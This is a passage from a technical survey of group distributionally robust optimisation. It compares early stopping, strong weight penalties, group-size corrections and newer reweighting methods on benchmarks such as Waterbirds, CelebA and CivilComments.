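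Such a drift violates the condition used to prove that group DRO and ERM converge to the same solution. In a linear classifier, the drift may still be harmless, because examples far from the boundary do not affect the max-margin solution.

Group DRO's weights depend only on training losses, so once a network has memorised a group, they cannot correct its failures on new examples from that group. In practice, this matters more than slow drift in the weights.

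Piratla and colleagues argue that group DRO protects small groups from overfitting because it shifts weight to another group before the loss on any one reaches zero. This protection lasts only while some group still has a substantial loss, so little of it can have remained late in Sagawa and colleagues' long runs.

The changing weights may still delay the decline in worst-group accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected later epochs for group DRO than for fixed reweighting on every dataset except Waterbirds. But the selected runs could also differ in other settings, so this is weak evidence that the changing weights cause a delay.

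### Groups whose loss stays high

In the example with groups A and B, B's loss includes a constant 0.5 that no choice of $\theta$ can remove. Without it, the group DRO solution would be $\theta=0.5$, with a loss of 0.25 on each group. The constant moves the solution to $\theta=0.75$, which raises A's loss. If the constant were 1, the solution would be $\theta=1$, with all the weight on B, even though no change in $\theta$ could reduce B's loss any further.

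Wrong labels create a similar floor. If a random 20% of the labels in a two-class group are wrong, a model that does not memorise individual examples cannot bring the group's expected loss below about 0.50. A clean group's loss can go much lower. The difference in loss then persists, as in the last row of the table, and the noisy group's share of the weight approaches 100%.

Piratla and colleagues observed this in a linear classifier with two input features, trained for 400 epochs. The data had 450 examples in a noisy group, 450 in a clean group and 100 in a clean minority group. They flipped 20% of the noisy group's training labels but left the test labels correct. The classifier was too simple to fit the wrong labels, and group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group.

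They compared group DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which favours groups whose training steps most reduce the average loss over all groups. Worst-group test loss, averaged over six runs, was 0.35 for group DRO and 0.25 for CGD. Group DRO's higher loss may come partly from less confident predictions rather than more errors. A version with handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 did measure accuracy, and worst-group accuracy was 88.8% for CGD and 85.9% for group DRO.

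Rare groups can hurt group DRO even when their labels are correct. In another linear test, the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the correct boundary rotated by 30 degrees from one group to the next. Group DRO split its weight equally between the two outer groups, so two examples received half the weight. CGD concentrated its weight on the middle group and had a worst-group test loss of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO.

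On real data, Piratla and colleagues found that group DRO scored below ERM on four of five evaluations from the *WILDS* collection. On FMoW, for example, where a model classifies land use in satellite images, worst-region accuracy was 30.8% with group DRO and 32.3% with ERM. The researchers suspect uneven label quality in two of the datasets but did not measure it. Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, and three of the four evaluations tested the models on new places or times instead of the training groups.

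Strong regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, keeps a network from memorising small groups, but it also keeps the loss on groups with noisy labels above zero, so their weights continue to grow. Without strong regularisation, the network can memorise the wrong labels too. The weights then stop growing, but the network no longer generalises well to the small groups.

### Outliers without group labels

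In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of DRO that use no group labels and give more weight to individual examples with high losses. One of them, CVaR, minimises the average loss over a chosen share of the examples, those with the highest losses.

They first trained a small network for 300 epochs on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Training and test losses fell steadily, but accuracy jumped up and down. Accuracy became stable when they removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that ERM fitted worst. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable again.

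Their remedy, DORO, ignores the small share of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, it raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, measured over 16 overlapping groups at the best validation epoch. It also reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 30 epochs from 21.5 to 16.8 points, but training remained less stable than with ERM, which had a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

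Ignoring high losses can also remove the examples that need protection. The stability test on CelebA ignored 1% of each batch, and blond men make up only 0.9% of the training images. In a separate test, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as Zhai and colleagues increased the share ignored, and was highest at 0.5%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending the idea to group DRO in future work.

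### A brake on growing weights

Another approach is to keep the hard groups but limit how much weight they can gain. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) does this for speech recognition, with each language as a group. Its models use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss based on the total probability of all the ways to align a transcript with the audio. Longer recordings usually have higher CTC losses, even if the model transcribes them well. Group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which has many long recordings, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best.

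Their method forms batches of similar total duration and divides each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp\!\big(\eta_qL_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h\exp\!\big(\eta_qL_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}$$

Under the new rule, a given loss adds less to a group's weight when that weight is already large, so a persistent difference in loss leads to a stable difference in weight. If two groups have constant losses of 2 and 1, group DRO eventually gives the first group all the weight. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new rule settles at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, where $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is 2.5 for both groups.

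Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models on five sets of languages. CTC-DRO outperformed both ordinary training and group DRO on all five, and reduced the worst language's error rate by up to 47.1%. CTC-DRO used a new weight update and new batches, while group DRO kept its original batches, so the comparison between them does not show how much each change contributed.

### STaR-DRO

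Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, changed more of the update. Their language models label messages between patients and clinicians with nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and each code is a group. The method works in four steps:

1. It replaces each group's latest loss with a moving average, to reduce noise from small batches.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, so only relative difficulty counts.
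3. It updates the weights with a rule that can set some of them to exactly zero, whereas group DRO's weights always stay positive.
4. It converts each weight into a multiplier for the training loss, which is never below 1.

With $m$ groups, the multiplier is

$$r_g=1+(U-1)\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{m\,q_g-1}{m-1}\Big)^{0.75},$$

where $U$ is the largest value allowed, typically between 10 and 30. With nine groups and $U=15$, a group that holds 24.5% of the weight has a multiplier of about 4.4. A group with no more than an equal share has a multiplier of 1, even if its weight is zero.

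The second step matters for long training because losses of 0.002 and 0.001 produce the same relative signal as losses of 2 and 1. The weights can therefore keep changing after group DRO's would have almost stopped. This could keep training focused on a hard group, or it could amplify meaningless differences between tiny losses. Fodeh and colleagues trained for only three epochs, so their results do not show which happens.

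They left reweighting off in the first epoch because early losses mostly reflect a model that has not yet learned useful features. Group DRO would keep those losses in its cumulative sum. But a late start and weak updates can together leave the weights nearly equal. In one such configuration, all nine weights stayed between 0.093 and 0.113 (an equal share is 0.111).

Fodeh and colleagues treat weight decay as part of the method and recommend values of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. On a model with 3 billion parameters, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank by a third, from about 0.12 to 0.08, though they describe this as roughly halving it.

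The next table gives their results on the same model when they removed one component at a time. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and sub-codes are finer categories within the codes.

| Method | Change in code F1 | Change in sub-code F1 | Mean group validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0.328 |
| Group DRO | −2.11 | −1.35 | 0.301 |
| STaR-DRO | +1.13 | +1.13 | 0.293 |
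| Without bounded multipliers | −0.55 | +0.14 | 0.310 |
| Without the moving average | +0.07 | +0.11 | 0.310 |
| Without relative losses | +0.27 | +1.03 | 0.319 |

Removing any of the three components reduced both the F1 gains and the improvement in validation loss. The bounded multipliers mattered most for code F1. Group DRO lowered the average group loss but made the labels less accurate, so a lower loss does not guarantee better decisions. The table does not report variation between runs, and several differences are small. It also includes no separate test of the delayed start.

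Group DRO lowered code F1 by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller of four Llama models and raised it by 0.8 points on the largest. Fodeh and colleagues report that STaR-DRO improved code F1 on all four, but on the smallest model it scored 77.78, slightly below the 77.86 from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Which results concern late training?

Most of the accuracies in these comparisons come from a selected checkpoint or a short run. Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison and Piratla and colleagues' benchmarks use the best validation epoch. CTC-DRO uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in 40 epochs. Piratla and colleagues followed the weights for 400 epochs, but only in small linear tests, and reported one test loss per method. DORO's curves show accuracy over time, but for methods that don't use group labels.

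These comparisons therefore add little to the long runs by Sagawa and colleagues and by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Neither study froze the group weights partway through a group DRO run and then continued training, which would separate the effect of changing weights from that of longer training.

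## How well does early stopping work, and what does it require?

Published accuracies for group DRO usually come from a checkpoint saved partway through training, not from the last epoch. After each epoch, researchers run the model on validation data, compute its accuracy in every group and note the lowest. They keep the checkpoint for which this lowest accuracy is highest:

$$t^*=\arg\max_t\ \min_g\ \hat A_g(\theta_t)$$

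Here $\hat A_g(\theta_t)$ is the validation accuracy in group $g$ after epoch $t$. Researchers usually use the same score to choose the learning rate and penalty, so they can select these settings and the epoch in one search. Sagawa and colleagues chose checkpoints this way when they compared group DRO with upweighting, but for their short runs they fixed the number of epochs in advance.

Another version of early stopping saves computing time by ending a run once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, called the patience. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares this with picking the best checkpoint afterwards, on classification tasks without groups. The metric that mattered in the end was usually the best criterion for picking a checkpoint, but tracking the loss used in training generally worked better for stopping with patience. Worst-group accuracy is probably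 a risky signal for patience, because it rests on few examples and can stall for several epochs by chance. Stopping with patience could easily have ended Delzer and Bender's group DRO runs too soon, since they often took hundreds of epochs to stabilise.

### Why stopping early helps

Early stopping leaves the loss and the group weights alone. It only changes which point on the training path becomes the final model.

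The linear model with 950 majority and 50 minority examples shows how early stopping can help. Under fixed reweighting, its spurious weight grows relative to its core weight as it memorises the rare examples. The model classifies a new minority example correctly if the example's core feature, which is typically 1, exceeds the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight. For a bird with a half-hidden bill and a core feature of 0.5, the model is right at time 1, when the ratio is 0.49, and wrong at time 5. Stopping at time 1 therefore preserves the correct classification, although the training loss would have kept falling.

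Sagawa and colleagues point out that early stopping ends training before the group losses have settled, which makes its effect hard to study rigorously. A stopping epoch that works well for one learning rate may also work badly for another.

### Does a short run act like subsampling?

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest a further reason why early stopping helps fixed reweighting. The sampler draws majority examples with replacement, so a short run shows the model only some of them, as subsampling would. Each draw misses a given example with probability $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of majority examples. After $k$ draws, the expected number of different examples seen is therefore

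$$N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^k\Big).$$

They write that their best reweighted CelebA model stopped after three epochs and had been trained on only 44% of the majority examples. These figures are inconsistent. CelebA has 138,503 training images of dark-haired people, and group balancing takes half of all draws from them. If an epoch consists of 162,770 draws, one for each training image, the formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Their appendix also lists the best epoch for this model as 6.2, averaged over repeated runs, by which time it would have been trained on 97%. The idea fits Waterbirds better. The best reweighted model there stopped after three epochs, when it would have been trained on about 64% of the landbirds on land.

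Even at 44%, early stopping only loosely resembles subsampling. The model would have seen each blond man many times and about 61,500 different dark-haired people, whereas subsampling every group to the size of the smallest keeps only 2,774 of them. The explanation is also weak for group DRO on CelebA, because the best runs lasted about 15 epochs, long enough for the model to see nearly every image.

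### How much accuracy depends on it

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection under two restrictions. In one, they chose settings and epochs by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In the other, they kept the group labels but considered only models trained to the last epoch with a weight decay of 0.0001. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four standard datasets.

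| Method | Full tuning | Chosen by average accuracy | No early stopping, weak weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Fixed reweighting by class | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Fixed reweighting by group | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Group DRO lost 14.9 points of worst-group accuracy when the model was chosen by average accuracy. Reweighting by class, which ignores the attribute during training, did 10.6 points better than that when the validation data had group labels. On these datasets, group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, which is also the paper's conclusion.

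Group DRO lost 10.3 points under the other restriction, but that restriction rules out strong weight decay as well as early stopping, so the drop can't be attributed to early stopping alone. The two probably contribute differently on each dataset. On CelebA, the best group DRO configuration already used a weak weight decay of 0.0001, so any drop there should come mainly from training to the end. On Waterbirds, the best configuration used a weight decay of 1, so losing strong weight decay may also contribute.

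Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compare the same methods with and without early stopping. They first infer each training example's group by training a classifier to find an attribute that predicts the label well in the training data but whose link with the label differs in a comparison dataset. One version of the classifier's training uses class labels for the comparison data and the other does not. They then train on the inferred groups with four methods, including mixup, which blends pairs of examples to break the link between attribute and label.

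Each cell in the next table gives worst-group test accuracy without early stopping, then with it.

| Method | Waterbirds, class labels | Waterbirds, no class labels | CelebA, class labels | CelebA, no class labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | 77.1 → 80.2 | 70.1 → 79.2 | 76.7 → 82.1 | 71.7 → 79.7 |
| Subsampling | 80.0 → 83.5 | 79.6 → 82.1 | 84.1 → 86.1 | 77.6 → 83.1 |
| Upsampling | 77.7 → 84.1 | 70.9 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 87.2 | 87.5 → 87.8 |
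| Mixup | 80.1 → 86.3 | 80.5 → 85.4 | 86.9 → 89.4 | 85.6 → 89.5 |

Early stopping helped in all 16 cases, though a few of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose by 3.1 to 9.1 points, while its average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 94.3% to 92.7% on CelebA with class labels.

These gains are much smaller than the 47-point gap between Sagawa and colleagues' short and long CelebA runs. The gain from early stopping depends on how long the runs without it last and how strongly they are regularised. The inferred groups also contain mistakes that give some rare examples the weight of a common group, so group DRO with the true labels might behave differently.

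### Group labels and small validation groups

Han and Zou describe their method as needing no group labels, but they choose when to stop training using worst-group accuracy on validation data with true group labels. This is common practice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses the same rule for every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels. Published results for such methods can therefore be better than a user without any group labels should expect.

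Even with the labels, the score can still be imprecise. If a model's true accuracy in a group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 150 examples and an accuracy of 85%, this is about 2.9 percentage points. The next table gives the standard errors for the validation sets, using group sizes from LaBonte and colleagues.

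| Dataset | Smallest validation group | Examples | Standard error at 85% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water | 133 each | 3.1 points |
| CelebA | Blond men | 182 | 2.6 points |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with negation | 613 | 1.4 points |
| CivilComments (four groups) | Toxic comments without a listed identity | 2,111 | 0.8 points |

Validation accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group would be much noisier if the validation set were not specially balanced. With the training data's proportions, the set's 1,199 images would include only about 14 waterbirds on land. The standard error of that group's accuracy would be 9.5 points, and a single image would change the accuracy by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

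Choosing the best of many epochs by measured accuracy biases that accuracy upward. If 50 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 85% and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard error of 2.9 points, the highest measurement will be about 6.5 points too high on average. The bias is usually smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes on the same images. Taking the lowest group's accuracy biases the result downward. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 85%, the lower of the two measurements averages about 83.4%.

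The noise in a comparison between two checkpoints depends on how many images only one of them classifies correctly. If there are 20 such images among the 150, the difference between the checkpoints' accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the selected checkpoint's accuracy, but that checkpoint may not be the best one.

Picking the wrong candidate matters more when the candidates differ widely. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' search, the five best group DRO runs on CelebA were within 0.8 points of each other on test data, so picking the wrong one of these would hardly have mattered. The risk is greater when some candidates are bad and the minority groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender found that with fewer configurations to choose from, they were less likely to pick one that fitted the few minority validation images by chance. When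 they tuned another repair method on the follicle images, the model with the best validation score also did best on test data. With inferred group labels, though, validation scores had no useful relationship to test scores, and selecting by them was about as good as picking at random.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) includes a test on artificial data where no single solution minimizes both total loss and worst-group loss. With 26,000 training examples, tuning on worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260, it could leave the worst group with a higher loss than tuning on total loss did.

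A checkpoint's worst-group accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of its features if its final layer will be replaced. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network in two ways, which gave worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0%. After they refitted the final layer on balanced validation data, the accuracies were 90.3% and 90.6%. They therefore refit the final layer of every saved checkpoint before ranking the checkpoints. This still requires validation group labels, and the scores are probably too optimistic because they rank the checkpoints on the same data they use for refitting.

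### Stopping without group labels

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which needs only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues tested it and the bias-unsupervised score, which also needs no group labels, for choosing between class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The bias-unsupervised score led to a different choice only on Waterbirds, where the method it selected reached 79.9% worst-group accuracy instead of 81.1%.

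They did not use these criteria to choose an epoch, which may be harder. In the CelebA validation set, blond men are 182 of the 3,056 blond people, or 6%. If accuracy fell by 47 points on blond men and did not change on blond women, accuracy on the blond class would fall by only 2.8 points. A 3-point improvement on blond women would offset that. On Waterbirds, where half of the validation waterbirds are on land, the same fall on that half would lower the class accuracy by more than 23 points.

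The unusual validation set also affects a more recent result. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that weights training examples using a small reference set. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy with validation group labels and 89.3% when mean validation accuracy guided the selection instead. But half of the validation birds are on the background that is unusual for their type, compared with 5% in training. A model that used only the background would average 50% on this validation set, so reliance on the background can be detected even from mean accuracy. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that are representative of the test data.

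Another option is to infer the validation groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) computes worst-group accuracy on groups that the model itself assigns, and uses this estimate to stop training. The method works in rounds, and a related rule decides how many to run. It stops at the first round whose score is more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

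below the best score so far, $p^*$, where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst inferred group. With a best score of 85% and 150 examples, the rule ignores any fall of less than 5.7 points. This guards against reacting to noise, but it can also miss a real decline of several points.

From the second round to the third, the estimated score fell from 70.2% to 65.7% on CelebA and from 82.1% to 79.3% on Waterbirds. On one artificial dataset, the estimate ranked the epochs less reliably, but the selected model still reached 93.7% on its worst group. Inferred groups can therefore be good enough for stopping even when they are partly wrong. They can also fail completely, as Delzer and Bender's follicle result shows.

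### Does it beat ERM on realistic data?

Zhai and colleagues object that reweighting and DRO have mostly failed to beat ERM on realistic benchmarks, citing *WILDS*. Piratla and colleagues' results on *WILDS*, also taken from the best validation epoch, support this claim.

CivilComments, which is also part of *WILDS*, is a clear exception in later work. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues divided the data into four groups and selected models for both methods by worst-group validation accuracy. They got 69.9% from group DRO (standard deviation 1.2 points) and 61.3% from ERM (2.0 points). For the 16 overlapping groups, Han and Zou list 70.0% for group DRO and 58.6% for ERM. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 78.7% on the 16 groups, using a method other than group DRO that fits its final layer to validation data with group labels.

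In CivilComments, unlike many *WILDS* tasks, the test groups also occur in the training data. Other tasks test models on new hospitals, regions or periods, and stopping group DRO early cannot protect against conditions that no training group represents. The objection is therefore much stronger for new environments than for known groups.

Careful model selection also helps ERM when the groups are known. On Waterbirds, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.0% for ERM at the end of Sagawa and colleagues' long run. Group DRO led the tuned ERM by 1.6 points, less than half the standard deviation of group DRO's accuracy over repeated runs. It led by 7.2 points on CelebA and 10.4 on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, reweighting by class reached 67.5%, so most of the improvement over ERM there did not require group labels during training.

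## How much do weight penalties and group-size corrections help?

With a strong ℓ2 penalty, group DRO kept worst-group accuracy high on Waterbirds and CelebA without early stopping. ERM did worse on the smallest groups with the same penalty than without it. Adding a correction for group size helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on CelebA.

### Strong penalties

An ℓ2 penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, usually with $\lambda=0.0001$ for ResNet-50. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1.0 on Waterbirds, where 0.1 was not enough to control overfitting. Neither ERM nor group DRO could then fit the training set perfectly. The table gives the results in percent.

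| Dataset | Method | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Same, with the usual penalty | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 96.6 |
| | ERM | 35.7 | 21.3 | 60.0 | 95.7 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 93.4 | 86.7 | 41.1 | 93.5 |
| | ERM | 40.4 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 95.8 |

A network trained with such a penalty can't fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the ERM model correctly classified only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The other 36 errors lowered its average training accuracy by less than one point, so correcting them would have done little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes. Group DRO kept training accuracy high in every group, and much of that accuracy carried over to new images because the penalty also narrowed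 the gap between training and test accuracy. On CelebA, that gap shrank from 59 points to 7 for group DRO's worst group.

The cost in average test accuracy was small: 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, compared with group DRO under the usual penalty.

Along with raising the penalty, Sagawa and colleagues lowered the learning rate to keep training stable, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. Each training step shrinks the parameters in proportion to the learning rate times $\lambda$, so the shrinkage per step rose about 100-fold on both datasets, much less than the change in $\lambda$ suggests. A lower learning rate also slows the fitting of the training data, much as a shorter run would. No experiment combined the low rate with the usual penalty, so some of group DRO's improvement may come from the learning rate. Batch normalisation makes the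 effects of the penalty and the learning rate hard to separate, because once a normalised layer's parameters have shrunk, a step of the same size changes its output more. The comparison between group DRO and ERM is more reliable, since both used the same settings.

The penalised model also worked fairly well with badly chosen groups. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

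On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with seven penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than without a penalty. They don't explain why. Fodeh and colleagues recommend weight decay for language models, but their runs lasted only three epochs. The evidence that a strong penalty can replace early stopping therefore comes from one network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets.

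### Why a weak penalty changes little

Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty has to raise the training loss noticeably to make much difference. They study the objective

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. It pulls the parameters towards their starting values $\theta^{(0)}$, whereas the penalty in the experiments above pulls them towards zero.

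In the two-point example, with targets 1 and −1 and a start at zero, the best penalised solution can be calculated exactly. The next table gives its predictions for the two points.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Average training loss with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 and −0.99 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 and −0.83 | 0.92 and −0.42 | 0.087 |
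| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.60 and 0.13 | 0.36 |

Any positive penalty makes the solution depend on the weights, though only negligibly for the weakest penalty. With the strongest penalty, unequal weights give the second prediction the wrong sign.

For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues' theorem covers very wide networks. If the average training loss ends below $\epsilon$, the penalised model's output on any new input of length at most 1 differs from that of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times

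$$d^{-1/4}+\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the width of the layers. Unlike the result for unpenalised training, this one does not require the group weights to settle, so it also applies to group DRO when its weights keep shifting.

The square root comes from the squared loss, as a linear model shows. Since the loss is half the squared error, an average loss of $\epsilon$ means that the squares of the $n$ training errors add up to $2n\epsilon$. The penalised parameters still differ from the ERM solution only by a combination of the training inputs, so small errors on those inputs imply a small difference in the parameters:

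$$\|\theta_{\text{pen}}-\theta_{\text{ERM}}\|\le\frac{\sqrt{2n\epsilon}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the smallest singular value of the input matrix, and it is small when one input is nearly a linear combination of the others. Cutting the training loss by a factor of 100 tightens the bound by a factor of 10. But with many examples and a small $s$, the bound can be too loose to be informative about a real model.

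Zhai and colleagues repeated their six-image test with weight penalties of 0.1 and 10. With 0.1, the training loss still fell to almost zero, and ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO ended at the same parameters. With 10, the loss stayed higher and the three methods ended at different parameters. The test did not measure which method classified new digits best.

Their theorem for logistic loss is weaker. It compares the penalised network with the max-margin classifier for the network's linear approximation, which does not depend on the group weights. If the training loss ends below $\epsilon$, the two agree on every input for which the max-margin output is larger in size than

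$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}}$$

for some constant $C$. This threshold falls very slowly. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.00000001 only roughly halves it, from $0.51\,C$ to $0.24\,C$. The theorem therefore leaves room for different predictions near the decision boundary, and many examples from small groups may be there.

Zhai and colleagues say that their theory justifies the results with strong penalties, which gave good worst-group accuracy but significantly lowered training accuracy. That description fits CelebA, where group DRO's average training accuracy fell from 100% to 95.0%, better than it fits Waterbirds, where it fell only to 99.1%. The Waterbirds result need not contradict the theorem, which is about the loss, because a strong penalty can keep a model's confidence low, and so its loss well above zero, even when it classifies nearly every training image correctly.

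### A correction for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap differed greatly between groups. In the penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

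The constant $C$ is a tunable hyperparameter. The square root follows the form of standard bounds on the generalisation gap, which shrink as the number of examples grows. The next table gives the correction for the smallest and largest groups of two datasets.

| Group | Training images | Correction with $C=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
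| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.054 |
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 0.007 |

Suppose the training loss is 0.20 for waterbirds on land and 0.35 for landbirds on land. Ordinary group DRO would treat the landbirds as the worst group. The group-size correction brings the totals to 0.47 and 0.38, so the waterbirds become the worst group and their training weight grows. It keeps growing relative to the landbirds' weight until the waterbirds' uncorrected loss is 0.23 below the landbirds'.

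The correction is a constant, so it does not directly affect the gradient for the parameters. It acts only through the group weights. It matters only for an objective that takes a maximum, because under ERM it would add the same number to every model's loss.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the correction together with the strong penalties, trying integer values of $C$ from 0 to 5. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, which removed more than a third of the errors, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds and from 93.5% to 93.4% on CelebA. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the gain there amounts to two images. The formula also predicts a small effect on CelebA, because its smallest group is 25 times as large as that of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues did not try the correction on MultiNLI.

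The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$. With $C=4$, the correction overcompensated, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

The correction cannot replace a penalty or early stopping. Ordinary group DRO weights barely move once all losses are close to zero, but the correction keeps changing them. With $\eta_q=0.1$, $C=2$ and equal losses, the weight of waterbirds on land relative to landbirds on land grows about tenfold every 100 rounds of updates. In a network that can memorise its training set, this would concentrate training on the 56 images of waterbirds on land, which the network has already fitted. The correction's estimate of the generalisation gap also stays fixed throughout training, whereas the real gap grows as the network memorises. The estimate also ignores differences in difficulty or label noise between groups of equal size.

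Later work treats $C$ as one of several settings to search over. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tuned it together with weight decay and the learning rate, and still used early stopping. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a version of group DRO with both a penalty strength and a parameter that limits how unequal the group weights can be. Its bilevel approach nests one optimisation problem inside another.

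### Flat solutions and group-aware priors

Sharpness-aware training penalises solutions whose loss rises steeply when the parameters move a little. It minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

In practice, each update first takes a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) points out that this requires a second forward and backward pass through the network. The result also depends strongly on $\rho$.

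If $L$ is the average loss, the choice of $\epsilon$ depends mostly on the large groups. *FairSAM* (2025), which studies corrupted images, warns that the gains can then be uneven and that some disadvantaged groups lose much more accuracy than others. Its remedy gives every group the same total weight and emphasises the examples whose loss rises most. SharpDRO combines the idea with group DRO. Its objective adds a sharpness term to the worst group's loss, but *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (2024) shows that the two terms together reduce to the worst group's loss at the shifted parameters.

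Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, measured what such a shift adds when the data have group labels. Their starting point is Bayesian: a prior is a probability distribution that says which parameters are plausible before training, and its logarithm acts as a penalty. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior. Their group-aware prior favours parameters that do well on a small labelled dataset in which rare groups have extra weight. Apart from an ℓ2 term, which they set to zero, the objective is

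$$\sum_{i}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\big[\ell(\theta+\rho\,\epsilon;\hat x,\hat y)\big],$$

where $(\hat x,\hat y)$ comes from the reweighted labelled data and $\epsilon$ is the direction of steepest increase in the loss, scaled to length 1.

They first trained each network with ERM and then fine-tuned the whole network with this objective. The table gives worst-group test accuracy followed by average test accuracy, in percent. The group DRO figures are the tuned results that Sagawa and colleagues published.

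| Dataset | ERM | Group-aware prior | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 93.8 / 95.6 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 90.2 / 91.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.8 / 82.5 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

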